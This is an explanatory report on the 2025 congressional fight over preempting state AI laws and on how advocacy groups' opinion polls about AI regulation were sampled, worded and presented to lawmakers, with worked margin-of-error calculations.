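# Public opinion polls on AI risk as a tool for lobbying Congress in 2025

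## What Congress was deciding on AI in 2025, and how an opinion poll works

In 2025 several American advocacy groups paid for opinion polls about artificial intelligence (AI) and took the results to Congress. They wanted to show lawmakers that voters favoured safety rules for AI companies and were wary of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. These are advocacy-sponsored polls, in which the group that pays wants a particular policy outcome and decides what to ask and what to release. An independent poll comes from a university, news organisation or research body that is not campaigning on the question.

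Congress argued about AI for much of 2025, mostly over who could write the rules and much less over what the rules should be. State legislatures had begun to regulate AI, but Congress largely had not. Republican leaders, the White House and parts of the industry wanted federal law to override state AI laws, which is called preemption. The first big attempt at preemption in 2025 was a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which became known as the moratorium.

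### The moratorium

State lawmakers filed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and by early June at least 75 new measures had passed in 28 states and the Virgin Islands, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). House Republicans responded with a 450-word section in that year's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which ran to more than a thousand pages and mainly covered taxes and spending.

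The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the measure, reproduced the section in full in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The section would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" in interstate commerce. Existing laws would have stayed on the books, but nobody could have applied them. The section defined an automated decision system as any process derived from AI, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences a human decision. On its face, that definition covers an ordinary credit-scoring formula.

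Under the moratorium, states could still enforce provisions that carried criminal penalties. They could also enforce a law whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, as long as it put no requirements or fees on AI that didn't apply to comparable technology. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the criminal exception was added late, so descriptions of the moratorium from early May may not match what the House passed.

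The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 to 214, with one member voting present. Ballotpedia (2025) counted no Democrats in favour and two Republicans against. The vote is poor evidence of what members thought about AI because it was on the whole package, including Medicaid, border security and the debt limit. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, wrote on 3 June that she would have voted no if she had known the AI section was in the bill.

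Supporters of suspending state AI laws argued that differing rules would slow American companies and let China take the lead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Opponents replied that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws.

Senate Republicans were moving the bill through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Byrd Rule requires the provisions of such a bill to bear on the budget, so a plain ban on enforcing state laws looked vulnerable. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium in June as a condition on federal money. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which has $42 billion for extending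 internet access. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog.

The amount of money at stake was in dispute. Cruz's office maintained that the condition applied only to a new sum of $500 million, which states were free to decline, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it applied to the whole programme. The federal government had committed the broadband money to states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cable. Cantwell said the new text blocked them from doing so until they certified that they would observe the pause. She said it also let the federal agency withdraw money already committed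 and reissue it with the condition attached. On this reading, Utah could have lost the use of $317 million without asking for a share of the new fund. Anyone wording a poll question about the Senate version therefore had to decide whether to describe the pause as voluntary.

By late June the opposition included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states. Cruz tried to save the measure by bargaining with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared for her state's laws on child safety and on AI imitations of musicians. They agreed to shorten it from ten years to five and to exempt those kinds of laws. Blackburn then backed out and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the section. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

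The 99–1 vote, which advocates have quoted ever since, overstates how lopsided the fight was. Cruz voted to strip out his own proposal once the deal had collapsed. The one vote against came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who had fought the moratorium and said that hours earlier it had looked as though it might survive. The article describes pressure on senators from governors, state officials and the parents of children who died after online harms. It does not mention polls, though Steyer's group had released one a month earlier.

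### Preemption after the 99–1 vote

In September, Cruz introduced a milder bill, the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations that got in their way and would leave state laws alone. But he published it alongside a broader policy framework, and R Street's sympathetic account, *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, lists preventing a "patchwork of burdensome AI regulation" among the framework's five pillars. The bill went to Cruz's own committee on 10 September, and *S. 2750*, from the bill tracker LegisLetter, shows no floor debate since.

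The more serious attempt came in November. On 17 November, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were looking to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump endorsed the idea the next day and called for "one Federal Standard". Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that the White House was drafting an executive order with the same aim, and that Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, had called the proposal a "poison pill".

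The attempt to put preemption in the defence bill lasted about two weeks. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, but said he was still looking at others. Neenan (2025) noted that several Republican lawmakers and governors had opposed the measure along with the Democrats. The final text of the bill, which MeriTalk described on its release, left preemption out, and the Senate approved it on 17 December.

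By then Trump had acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a statute for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but spare those on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI. Child safety had been one of Blackburn's main objections in June.

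An executive order is not a statute, and critics of the order argue that a president has no power to cancel state laws. Congress had passed no preemption law by 29 November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year's attempts. The leading bill by then was the FRONTIER Act, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It would impose safety duties on the largest AI developers and preempt some state rules, and Trahan was revising it so that stricter state laws would survive. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had found that no AI bill had enough support to pass. The lobbying that began in 2025 therefore continues, over much the same question.

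Some of the groups lobbying Congress worried mainly about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control. They generally wanted Congress to require safety testing of the most powerful systems and to leave state AI laws in place until there was a similarly strong federal law. Some also wanted to halt the development of superintelligence. To get any of this, they needed Republicans to vote against the wishes of a Republican president and a well-funded industry. Evidence that Republican voters agreed with the groups could help a Republican member defend such a vote. The groups usually had to present this evidence first to senior staff: the chief of staff, who runs a member's office, and the legislative director, who oversees its policy work and advises on votes.

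### How a poll works

A poll estimates the opinions of a large group, called the population, by surveying a small part of it, called the sample. The pollster has to define the population. "Americans" might mean all adults, registered voters or people likely to vote in the next election, and these groups can give different answers.

In the textbook case, the pollster draws the sample at random, so everyone in the population has the same chance of selection. That is expensive, and most people a pollster calls do not answer. Many polls instead use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster draws a sample from the panel and adjusts it to resemble the population.

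The adjustment is called weighting. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 respondents have university degrees, but only 40% of voters do. The pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a half. If half the graduates support a law and 70% of the others do, the raw result is 58% support and the weighted result is 62%. But weighting can correct only for the traits the pollster chooses. People who join online panels may well be more comfortable with technology than other voters of the same age and education. Weighting by age and education would not correct for that difference, which could affect the results of a poll about AI.

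The topline is the overall percentage of respondents who gave each answer. Pollsters also break results down by subgroup, such as Republicans, women or people over 65. An advocate visiting a Republican office will usually care more about the Republican figure than about the topline, but the Republican figure is based on fewer interviews.

The margin of error measures how much that matters. It is the range within which chance in sampling alone would usually move a result, where "usually" means 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, it is

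1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The expression is largest when opinion is evenly split, at p = 0.5, where it is about 0.98/√n. Pollsters commonly quote this maximum for the whole survey. For example, a poll that Common Sense Media carried out with the polling firm Echelon Insights and released in May 2025 found that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed the ten-year moratorium. The square root of 1,022 is about 32, so the maximum is about 0.98/32 = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If this had been a simple random sample, the true figure would probably lie between 56% and 62%.

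Halving the margin of error takes four times as many interviews, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Subgroups are smaller than the full sample, so their margins are wider. For 250 people the margin is 6.2 points, and for the gap between two subgroups of that size it is nearly 9 points, so a 7-point difference between, say, younger and older Republicans could easily be chance. Weighting widens the margin a little further. In the example of the graduates, the 1,000 weighted interviews carry about as much information as 857 unweighted ones, and the margin rises from 3.1 points to 3.3.

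All of this covers only chance error in sampling. The formula assumes random selection, which an online panel does not provide, so a panel survey's margin of error is at best an approximation. The margin also doesn't account for leading questions or for respondents who had never thought about the subject until the survey raised it, so a poll with a margin of 3 points can be wrong by 15.

A member of Congress can learn little about their own constituents from even a perfect national sample. If 1,022 respondents were spread evenly, there would be about 20 per state and two or three per House district. Finding out what one district's voters think requires paying for a separate poll there or estimating the answer with a statistical model.

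## Who paid for the polls, and whom they interviewed

The sponsor of a poll chooses a pollster, a population and a way of finding people to interview. These choices determine whose opinions the poll can measure. They also affect how a congressional office receives the results, because a Republican member may discount a survey from a progressive campaign group however good the sample is.

### The sponsors

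Polling on AI risk for use in Washington goes back at least to 2023, when the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit founded by Daniel Colson, began releasing surveys. In August 2023 it worked on a survey with YouGov, an established polling company. *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, a list by the consumer group Public Citizen of polls that support its own position, includes that survey. In June 2024 the institute interviewed 1,040 people and gave the results first to TIME, which described the institute as an advocate of "a more cautious path" in AI development. In January 2025 it surveyed 1,228 people for Transformer, a publication about AI politics. Colson explained the purpose in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, saying that leaders were free to go against their constituents' wishes but should know what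 they were.

In a 2026 appeal to donors, the AI Policy Institute said it had delivered its polling directly to senior policymakers in both parties. It had recently received two grants worth $1.635 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and planned to spend about a quarter of a $3.87 million budget on polling, research and events. Colson, who runs the institute, also runs the AI Policy Network, a lobbying non-profit. The institute calls itself an independent research organisation, but it wants stricter oversight of AI and writes its own questions, so its surveys are advocacy-sponsored polls.

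The moratorium brought in sponsors with other concerns. Common Sense Media rates films and apps for parents and is funded by grants, donations and licensing income. It was leading 77 organisations against the measure when it released *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a donor-funded conservative think tank, objected that the moratorium would eliminate state laws protecting children from predatory chatbots. It published its poll in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025).

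Demand Progress, a progressive group, had also campaigned against the moratorium, and by October it was fighting Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act. It asks the public for donations and, as a 501(c)(4) non-profit, can keep donors' names private. It announced its first 2025 poll in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) and published a second as *National AI Toplines* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute has worked since 2014 to steer technology away from large-scale risks. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Of these sponsors, the institute asked the most about superintelligence. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the survey, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a longer account.

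The industry polled too. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, wanted one national policy in place of state laws. It released its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) while the Senate was considering the moratorium.

| Sponsor | Pollster | Interviews in 2025 | Sample | Population | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, for Transformer | In-house | 19–21 January | 1,228 | Americans; voter status not given | Online panels |
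| Common Sense Media | Echelon Insights | Mid-May | 1,022 | Voters | Not given in the release |
| TechNet | Morning Consult | 3–4 June | 2,065 | Registered voters | Online |
| Institute for Family Studies | YouGov | 18 June | 763 | People who voted in 2024 | YouGov's online panel |
| Demand Progress | Bullfinch Group | 6–11 September | 1,700, within a sample of 2,000 adults | Registered voters | Online |
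| Future of Life Institute | Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October | 2,000 | Adults | Online, by text message and panel |
| Demand Progress | Tavern Research | 24–25 November | 2,257 | Likely voters | Online panels |

### Adults or voters

Members of Congress answer to voters, so most of these sponsors interviewed voters rather than all adults, which changes the results slightly. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports Bullfinch's results for both groups. On all four questions, the answer that suited the sponsor was 3 points more popular among registered voters than among all adults. For example, 79% of registered voters and 76% of adults thought AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release.

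Unregistered adults made up only 15% of the sample but lowered the average by 3 points, so they must have been about 20 points less favourable than voters (0.15 × 20 = 3), mostly because more of them were unsure. Demand Progress's press release reported only voters' answers, which is defensible in a message to Congress. The 3-point difference hardly matters when nearly four in five agree, though it would if opinion were close to evenly split.

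Not all registered voters vote. Of those in TechNet's sample, 10% had not voted in 2024 and 25% had not voted in the 2022 House elections. A member of Congress worried about a midterm might therefore prefer a sample of likely voters, but each pollster has its own test of who is likely to vote. Samples were also described inconsistently. Public Citizen described the Common Sense Media sample as likely voters in one place and registered voters in another. Bryson Gillette interviewed adults but labelled some of its percentages as shares "of voters".

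Pollsters also have to define "Republican." They can count people who call themselves Republicans or people who voted for Donald Trump. TechNet's sample had 819 self-described Republicans and 926 Trump voters. A sponsor who plans to show the results for Republicans to a Republican congressional office should choose the definition before the interviews start.

### National or district samples, and partisan names

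All seven polls were national. Polling one House district takes as many interviews as polling the whole country with the same precision, because the margin of error depends on sample size and hardly at all on population size. Few sponsors can pay for that many interviews in more than a handful of districts.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposes the large technology companies, surveyed the districts of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the members behind the leading preemption bill, and announced that their constituents opposed the bill. It surveyed 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district. In early 2026, the AI Policy Institute conducted about 283 interviews in each of ten competitive House districts and pooled the results for *New Polling* (2026).

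The sponsor's politics matter more with a national poll, which has no local result to hold a member of Congress's attention. Demand Progress attacked Cruz and "Big Tech" in the subheading of its October release, so a Republican aide might have stopped reading before reaching the sample size. But the group also cited a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, which Republicans would find harder to dismiss as partisan. Demand Progress' *Poll* (2025) shows that the group gave up on Republicans in November and targeted Democratic leaders instead.

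A conservative sponsor can show a Republican office that opposition to the moratorium was not confined to the left, but that does not make the sponsor neutral. The Institute for Family Studies had taken a side on the moratorium, as had Demand Progress.

Sponsors can also benefit from a pollster's reputation. Echelon Insights is a Republican firm, and its co-founder Kristen Soltis Anderson spoke for the findings in Common Sense Media's release. The Future of Life Institute hired Bryson Gillette, whose founder, Bill Burton, had been a spokesman for Barack Obama. A firm that works for Republican candidates will lose business if it misreads Republican voters, which is some reason to trust its sampling but less reason to trust its questions, because the sponsor has a say in them.

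Hiring one Democratic and one Republican firm is a better way to address suspicions of partisan bias. Fox News (2025) does this for its own polls, and Common Sense Media (2026) did it for a later survey of families, hiring Lake Research Partners, a Democratic firm, alongside Echelon.

### What 763 interviews can support

The Institute for Family Studies had the smallest sample of the seven, 763 people, and made some of the boldest claims. Toscano and Bailey reported that 55% of voters opposed the moratorium, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure, which they summarised as bipartisan opposition by 3 to 1. They gave no margin of error, but for a simple random sample of this size it is at most 0.98/√763, or 3.5 points. If half the respondents had voted for Trump, the maximum margin for that group of about 380 would be 0.98/√380, or 5 points.

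Among Trump voters, Toscano and Bailey found 44% opposed and 23% in favour, a lead of 21 points. The margin on a lead is wider than the margin on a single percentage. For two answers to the same question, with shares p and q, it is

1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²)/n).

With p = 0.44, q = 0.23 and n = 380, the margin of error on the lead is 8 points, so the lead probably lies between 13 and 29. Even the low end of that range supports the claim that more Trump voters opposed the moratorium than supported it. Common Sense Media's poll, conducted by a different firm, also found more opposition than support among Republicans, by 50% to 31%.

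The poll contradicts the claim that most Trump voters opposed the moratorium, because 44% plus the 5-point margin of error is still less than half. Toscano and Bailey didn't make that claim, but readers could infer it from "bipartisan opposition by 3 to 1." Among Trump voters, the ratio was less than 2 to 1. Even for the whole sample, sampling error alone would allow a ratio between about 2.5 to 1 and 3.7 to 1.

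Their figure for voters aged 18 to 34, "more than 7-to-1", is much less reliable. If a fifth of the sample was that young, about 150 people were in this age group, and about 15 of them supported the moratorium. Five fewer supporters would have made the ratio more than 10 to 1.

A sponsor who wants a margin of error of 3.5 points for Trump voters alone needs to interview about 760 of them. That means doubling the whole sample or paying for extra interviews with Trump voters.

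### Online panels and "randomly selected"

That arithmetic is only approximate for an online panel. YouGov's respondents volunteered for its panel, according to the method note for its survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AAPOR (2022), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for American pollsters, classes such "opt-in" samples separately from random ones.

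AAPOR has been uneasy for years about margins of error for opt-in samples. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a conference talk by the pollster Gary Langer, collects AAPOR's statements on the subject, including one that calls the practice "misleading". AAPOR's code of ethics now allows a measure of precision for an opt-in sample only if the pollster explains the model behind it, how they validated the assumptions and how they did the calculation. AAPOR's guidance (2016) lists the ordinary formula as one of four common approaches, so pollsters may use it, but most of the 2025 sponsors left out the explanation. On this point the Institute for Family Studies, which printed no margin, was closer to the rules than the sponsors that printed one without explaining it.

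The printed margins of error aren't comparable with one another either. The Future of Life Institute's 2.2 points for 2,000 interviews and Demand Progress's 2.38 for 1,700 match the simple formula, which makes no allowance for weighting. The AI Policy Institute's January poll had a margin of 3.5 points for 1,228 interviews, where the simple formula gives 2.8. If the difference is an allowance for weighting, those interviews carried about as much information as 784 unweighted ones.

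The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which does recruit at random, discloses that weighting widened its margin of error from 2.7 points to 3.48. The same adjustment would widen the Future of Life Institute's margin to about 2.8 points. Ranking polls by their published margins may therefore favour the less careful pollster.

Bryson Gillette reported that it interviewed people for the Future of Life Institute's survey "online via SMS and panel" and that "All respondents were randomly selected." This could be true of the people who got text messages. Fox News's pollsters, for example, draw names at random from a national file of registered voters and text some of them a link to the questions. It could also be true of the panel, because a few panels recruit their members at random.

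Most panels are made up of volunteers, so choosing among their members at random does not produce a random sample of adults. Bryson Gillette did not identify the panel or the source of the phone numbers, or report how many respondents came from each. Without those details, readers cannot check whether the sample was random, and it would be prudent to treat it as opt-in.

Online panels probably include too many tech-minded people, but that doesn't necessarily favour the sponsor. In Bryson Gillette's data, 39% of daily AI users supported unrestricted development, among the highest shares of any group. A sample with too many of them would make the public look less cautious than it is.

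Fraud is a separate and growing problem. Some people lie to qualify for a panel's rewards, and others let software answer for them. Langer cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that found signs of AI-generated answers in 6% to 19.6% of cases on the panels it tested, except for one panel where the figure was 41%. YouGov has apologised for a 2024 study of churchgoing for the Bible Society, in which it failed to switch on some of its fraud checks. YouGov thought the fake respondents had moved the key result by a few points. The Bible Society had no access to the checks and relied on YouGov's assurances. An advocacy group that buys a poll on AI is in much the same position.

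Fraud on this scale could not have created the opposition to the moratorium. To produce the 37-point lead in the Institute for Family Studies poll, 37% of the interviews would have to be fake, with every fake respondent opposing the moratorium. Fraud can distort results for small groups more, because fake respondents can cluster in them, as they did in the churchgoing study. This is another reason to distrust the 7-to-1 figure for young voters.

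The AI Policy Institute has said more about its panels than most sponsors have. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it named its supplier, Cint, and said it gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. Cint is a marketplace that resells access to many panels, and Langer cites research in which marketplaces produced worse data than companies' own panels.

The institute defends its polling by citing a 2023 test in which YouGov repeated some of its questions word for word and got similar answers. This is good evidence that the institute's supplier did not produce wildly inaccurate results. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the test could not detect a bias shared by both panels.

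Sponsors accept these risks because opt-in panels are cheap and fast. YouGov interviewed the Institute for Family Studies' sample in a day, and the results came out on 25 June, six days before the Senate voted. Annenberg needed more than a month to complete 1,320 interviews. Independent pollsters make the same trade-off, including the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025), which used opt-in panels for its survey on AI regulation.

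### What sponsors have to disclose

Pollsters who follow AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* name the sponsor, the firm that conducted the poll and the original source of the money if it wasn't the sponsor. They publish the exact wording of the questions behind any reported result, along with any earlier material that might have influenced the answers. They also report the population, the dates, the weighting and how they recruited the sample. AAPOR expects this of all survey researchers, members or not, in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), but an advocacy group breaks no law by ignoring this professional code.

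By these standards, TechNet, an industry group, disclosed the most in 2025. It published every question in order, with the results and a detailed breakdown of the sample. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording and results by party for the January poll.

Demand Progress published the wording of both its polls. The September questions appear to have been part of a longer survey, but the published document does not include any questions that came before them. In November, the number of people answering fell from 2,257 on the early questions to 1,468 on the last, without explanation. If the missing third quit partway through, the final results describe only the people who finished the survey.

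The other sponsors released less. The Institute for Family Studies printed its question and answer options in a footnote, without full tables. Common Sense Media's press release left out the dates, method and margin of error, but linked to further material. The Future of Life Institute published a slide deck that includes the descriptions of advanced AI that respondents read, but not the full questionnaire or tables. It released more detail about its next poll, in February 2026. *AI Principles* (2026) reports the results question by question, with a margin of error of 4.7 points for 1,004 interviews.

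## Wording questions about AI rules and state AI laws

People can give very different answers about the same law, depending on how a pollster describes it. In Common Sense Media's May 2025 poll, 59% of the 1,022 voters surveyed opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, while 81% of the same sample agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Among Republicans, 50% opposed the ban and 78% agreed with the statement.

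Some of the gap reflects a real difference between the questions. The 59% were judging a provision of the budget bill, and some Republicans presumably wanted the whole bill to pass. The statement didn't mention the bill, and it began by calling advances in AI exciting but risky, which few people would dispute. Some people also tend to agree with statements in polls, whatever the subject.

### Acquiescence

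Respondents tend to agree with or support whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. It is strongest among people who are in a hurry or have no settled view, and many voters have never needed one on AI legislation. A pollster can check for it by also asking the question in reverse. If 70% of people say they support a law, no more than 30% should say yes when asked whether they oppose it.

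In a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." When asked about opposition instead, 37% said they opposed such regulation. The two figures total 108%, before counting anyone undecided, so at least 8 points must have come from people agreeing with whichever version they were shown. If all the excess was on the supporters' side, true support was at most 63%, which is still a majority.

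In the same survey, Anthis and colleagues tested one-sided background text in a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support for the pause was 69.1% when the question included supporters' arguments and 65.9% when it included critics' arguments. The difference is about the size of the survey's margin of error, so the arguments may have had no effect. But both versions asked whether respondents supported the pause, so acquiescence could have raised both figures.

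People also tend to agree with general statements more than they support specific proposals. In November 2022, MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I believe AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection." Its *Harris AI Poll* found 82% support for government regulation. Two months later, Monmouth University asked about having a federal agency regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. ChatGPT came out between the two polls, and a federal agency is a bigger commitment than unspecified regulation, so acquiescence (the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content) probably explains only part of the 27-point gap.

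People will even agree with statements that contradict one another. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters quotations from five public figures without naming the speakers. They included the investor Marc Andreessen, who called developing AI a moral obligation, and Senator Josh Hawley, who called it a threat to working people. More voters agreed than disagreed with each quotation, though for Andreessen's the split was only 32% to 31%.

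The direction of acquiescence bias in a question about the moratorium depends on the wording. If a pollster asks whether people support or oppose a law that would stop states from regulating AI, acquiescence adds to support for the moratorium, so any majority against it, if anything, understates the opposition. If the pollster asks people to agree that Congress should leave the states alone, acquiescence adds to the opposition. Advocates therefore have more reason to trust Common Sense Media's 59% figure than its 81% figure.

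### The moratorium questions, word for word

Both sides of the preemption debate polled on state AI laws in the summer of 2025 and again in November, when Republican leaders wanted to put preemption in the defence bill. Toscano and Bailey published the June question for the Institute for Family Studies, which asked a version about the defence bill in November. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, an industry trade association, repeated a question from TechNet's June survey.

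| Poll, 2025 | Question | States' side | Other side | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 20–22 May | Support or oppose a budget-bill provision preempting state AI regulation for ten years (paraphrase) | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| TechNet, 3–4 June | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 29% | 71% | No such option |
| Toscano and Bailey, 18 June | Support or oppose legislation "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% | 18% | 27% |
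| Institute for Family Studies, November | Support or oppose adding "a provision to a military spending bill" that would block states from regulating AI | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| TechNet, 22–24 November | Same as in June | 29% | 71% | No such option |

The Institute for Family Studies' June question is the plainest of these. It states which body would act, what the effect would be and how long it would last, without giving an argument for either side. Respondents could strongly or mildly support the measure, strongly or mildly oppose it, or answer "Not sure". Supporters of the moratorium might object to the word "block", but the House text did bar states from enforcing their AI laws.

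The question fits the Senate version less well. By 18 June, Cruz had made the ban a condition of receiving broadband money, which Toscano and Bailey explained in their article but not to respondents. Some people who would oppose a ban might accept a pause that states could, at least on paper, refuse. The 55% therefore measures opinion on what the House had passed.

The "Not sure" option made the result less dramatic. If YouGov had left it out and the 27% who chose it had split like everyone else, opposition would have been 75% (55/73). If they had all been in favour, the result would have been 55% to 45%. A sponsor who wants a large number will be tempted to drop the option, but a congressional office ought to know that about a quarter of voters had no opinion.

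In November, the defence-bill wording produced almost the same answers as the June question. Among Trump voters, 43% were opposed, 25% in favour and 32% unsure. The institute claimed in its highlights that "Majorities across parties" rejected the idea, but its own figure for Trump voters contradicts this.

Common Sense Media's poll is harder to judge because its press release paraphrases the moratorium question and doesn't give the order of the questions. A more detailed news report, Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*, prints several of the agree-or-disagree statements but doesn't give the order either, so what voters heard before the moratorium question is unknown.

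The order of the questions matters because much of the survey was about children. Among voters, 93% worried about children seeing highly sexualised AI-generated content and 90% worried about the effect of social media on the young. If these questions came first, voters would have been thinking about dangers to children when they answered the question about the moratorium. The statements could have had a similar effect. For example, 77% agreed that Congress should not take away the states' right to make laws about technology.

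Comparison with the Institute for Family Studies poll gives some idea of how much the earlier questions could have mattered. Opponents of the moratorium led by 34 points in Common Sense Media's poll and by 37 in the institute's. They led by 19 points among Republicans in Common Sense Media's poll and by 21 among Trump voters in the institute's. Common Sense Media's poll had fewer undecided voters, but support and opposition were both higher. So if the earlier questions pushed people towards an opinion, they did not noticeably widen the lead, which makes the lead a safer figure to quote than the 59%.

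The more loaded verb "weaken" did not produce a bigger majority either. In its 2026 poll of Jay Obernolte's California district, the Tech Oversight Project reported that 56% opposed his efforts to "weaken" the state's AI laws on catastrophic risk. About the same share opposed the moratorium when asked a plainly worded question, although the comparison is loose because the 2026 poll covered only one district and came a year later.

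### One national policy or 50 state policies

In its June and November polls, TechNet asked its main question twice in the same interview, and the published questionnaires show what came in between. The share preferring a single national policy rose from 71% to 76% in June and from 71% to 75% in November.

Respondents to the June survey first said how concerning it was that China could be winning the AI race. They then said whether a single national standard was important so that America could set standards for the rest of the world. They chose between one national policy and 50 state policies only after answering these two questions. In one of the nine questions that followed, they read that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills, then said how concerned they were that this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. Others were about start-ups, jobs and security.

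Only one of the nine included an argument for state laws, a single sentence saying that federal regulation was too slow and states should lead. It came after two sentences about the harm to start-ups, and the pollster then asked only how concerned respondents were about start-ups. At the end, respondents read "Sometimes, people change their mind over the course of a survey" and made the choice again.

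The one-sided questions therefore seem to have moved opinion by 4 or 5 points. TechNet headlined the later figure both times, 76% in *New Poll* and 75% in *New Poll* (2025). The earlier 71% is the better measure, though respondents had already been asked about China and a single standard.

Most of TechNet's majority came from the limited answers its question allowed. Respondents had to choose between one national policy and 50 state policies, with no option for "both" or "don't know." In Common Sense Media's poll, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. On TechNet's other June questions about state and national AI rules, which included a "don't know" option, between 14% and 23% of respondents chose it.

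The choice also didn't match the one before the Senate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the moratorium supplied no federal replacement for the state laws it would have suspended. In the past, Congress has typically replaced the state laws it overrode with a federal rule. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a reply to two defenders of preemption, calls the comparison between coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws a "false choice", because there was essentially no lasting federal AI law.

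TechNet's 71% and the institute's 55% can therefore both be accurate. A voter may want a single federal law and also object to Congress suspending state laws before it has written one. The institute's question was closer to the decision Congress faced in 2025. TechNet's question better fits a bill such as the FRONTIER Act of 2026, which would combine federal safety duties with some preemption.

TechNet's statements resembled supporters' arguments in the Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* argued that no single state should "set AI rules for the entire country" and warned of an "unworkable patchwork". In June, 63% of voters polled agreed with TechNet's statement that individual states should not control AI development for the rest of the country. This kind of question can show whether an argument appeals to people, but not what they would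 think after hearing the reply.

In November, TechNet tested this statement with a split sample, giving each half a different version. One version used "Individual states" and the other used "Large states like California or Texas." Agreement was 64% with the first and 60% with the second, a difference that chance alone could produce with about 1,000 people in each half. But disagreement rose from 17% to 23%, which is more than chance would usually produce, so naming the states made some voters more willing to defend them.

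Another TechNet question combined two claims: that states and localities "may not have the knowledge and capacity" to spot security weaknesses, and that they should not set national security standards for AI. In June, 69% agreed. Many people would oppose a state legislature setting national security standards but still want it to regulate chatbots. In its June summary, TechNet changed "may not have" to "do not have", and in its November summary it dropped "national".

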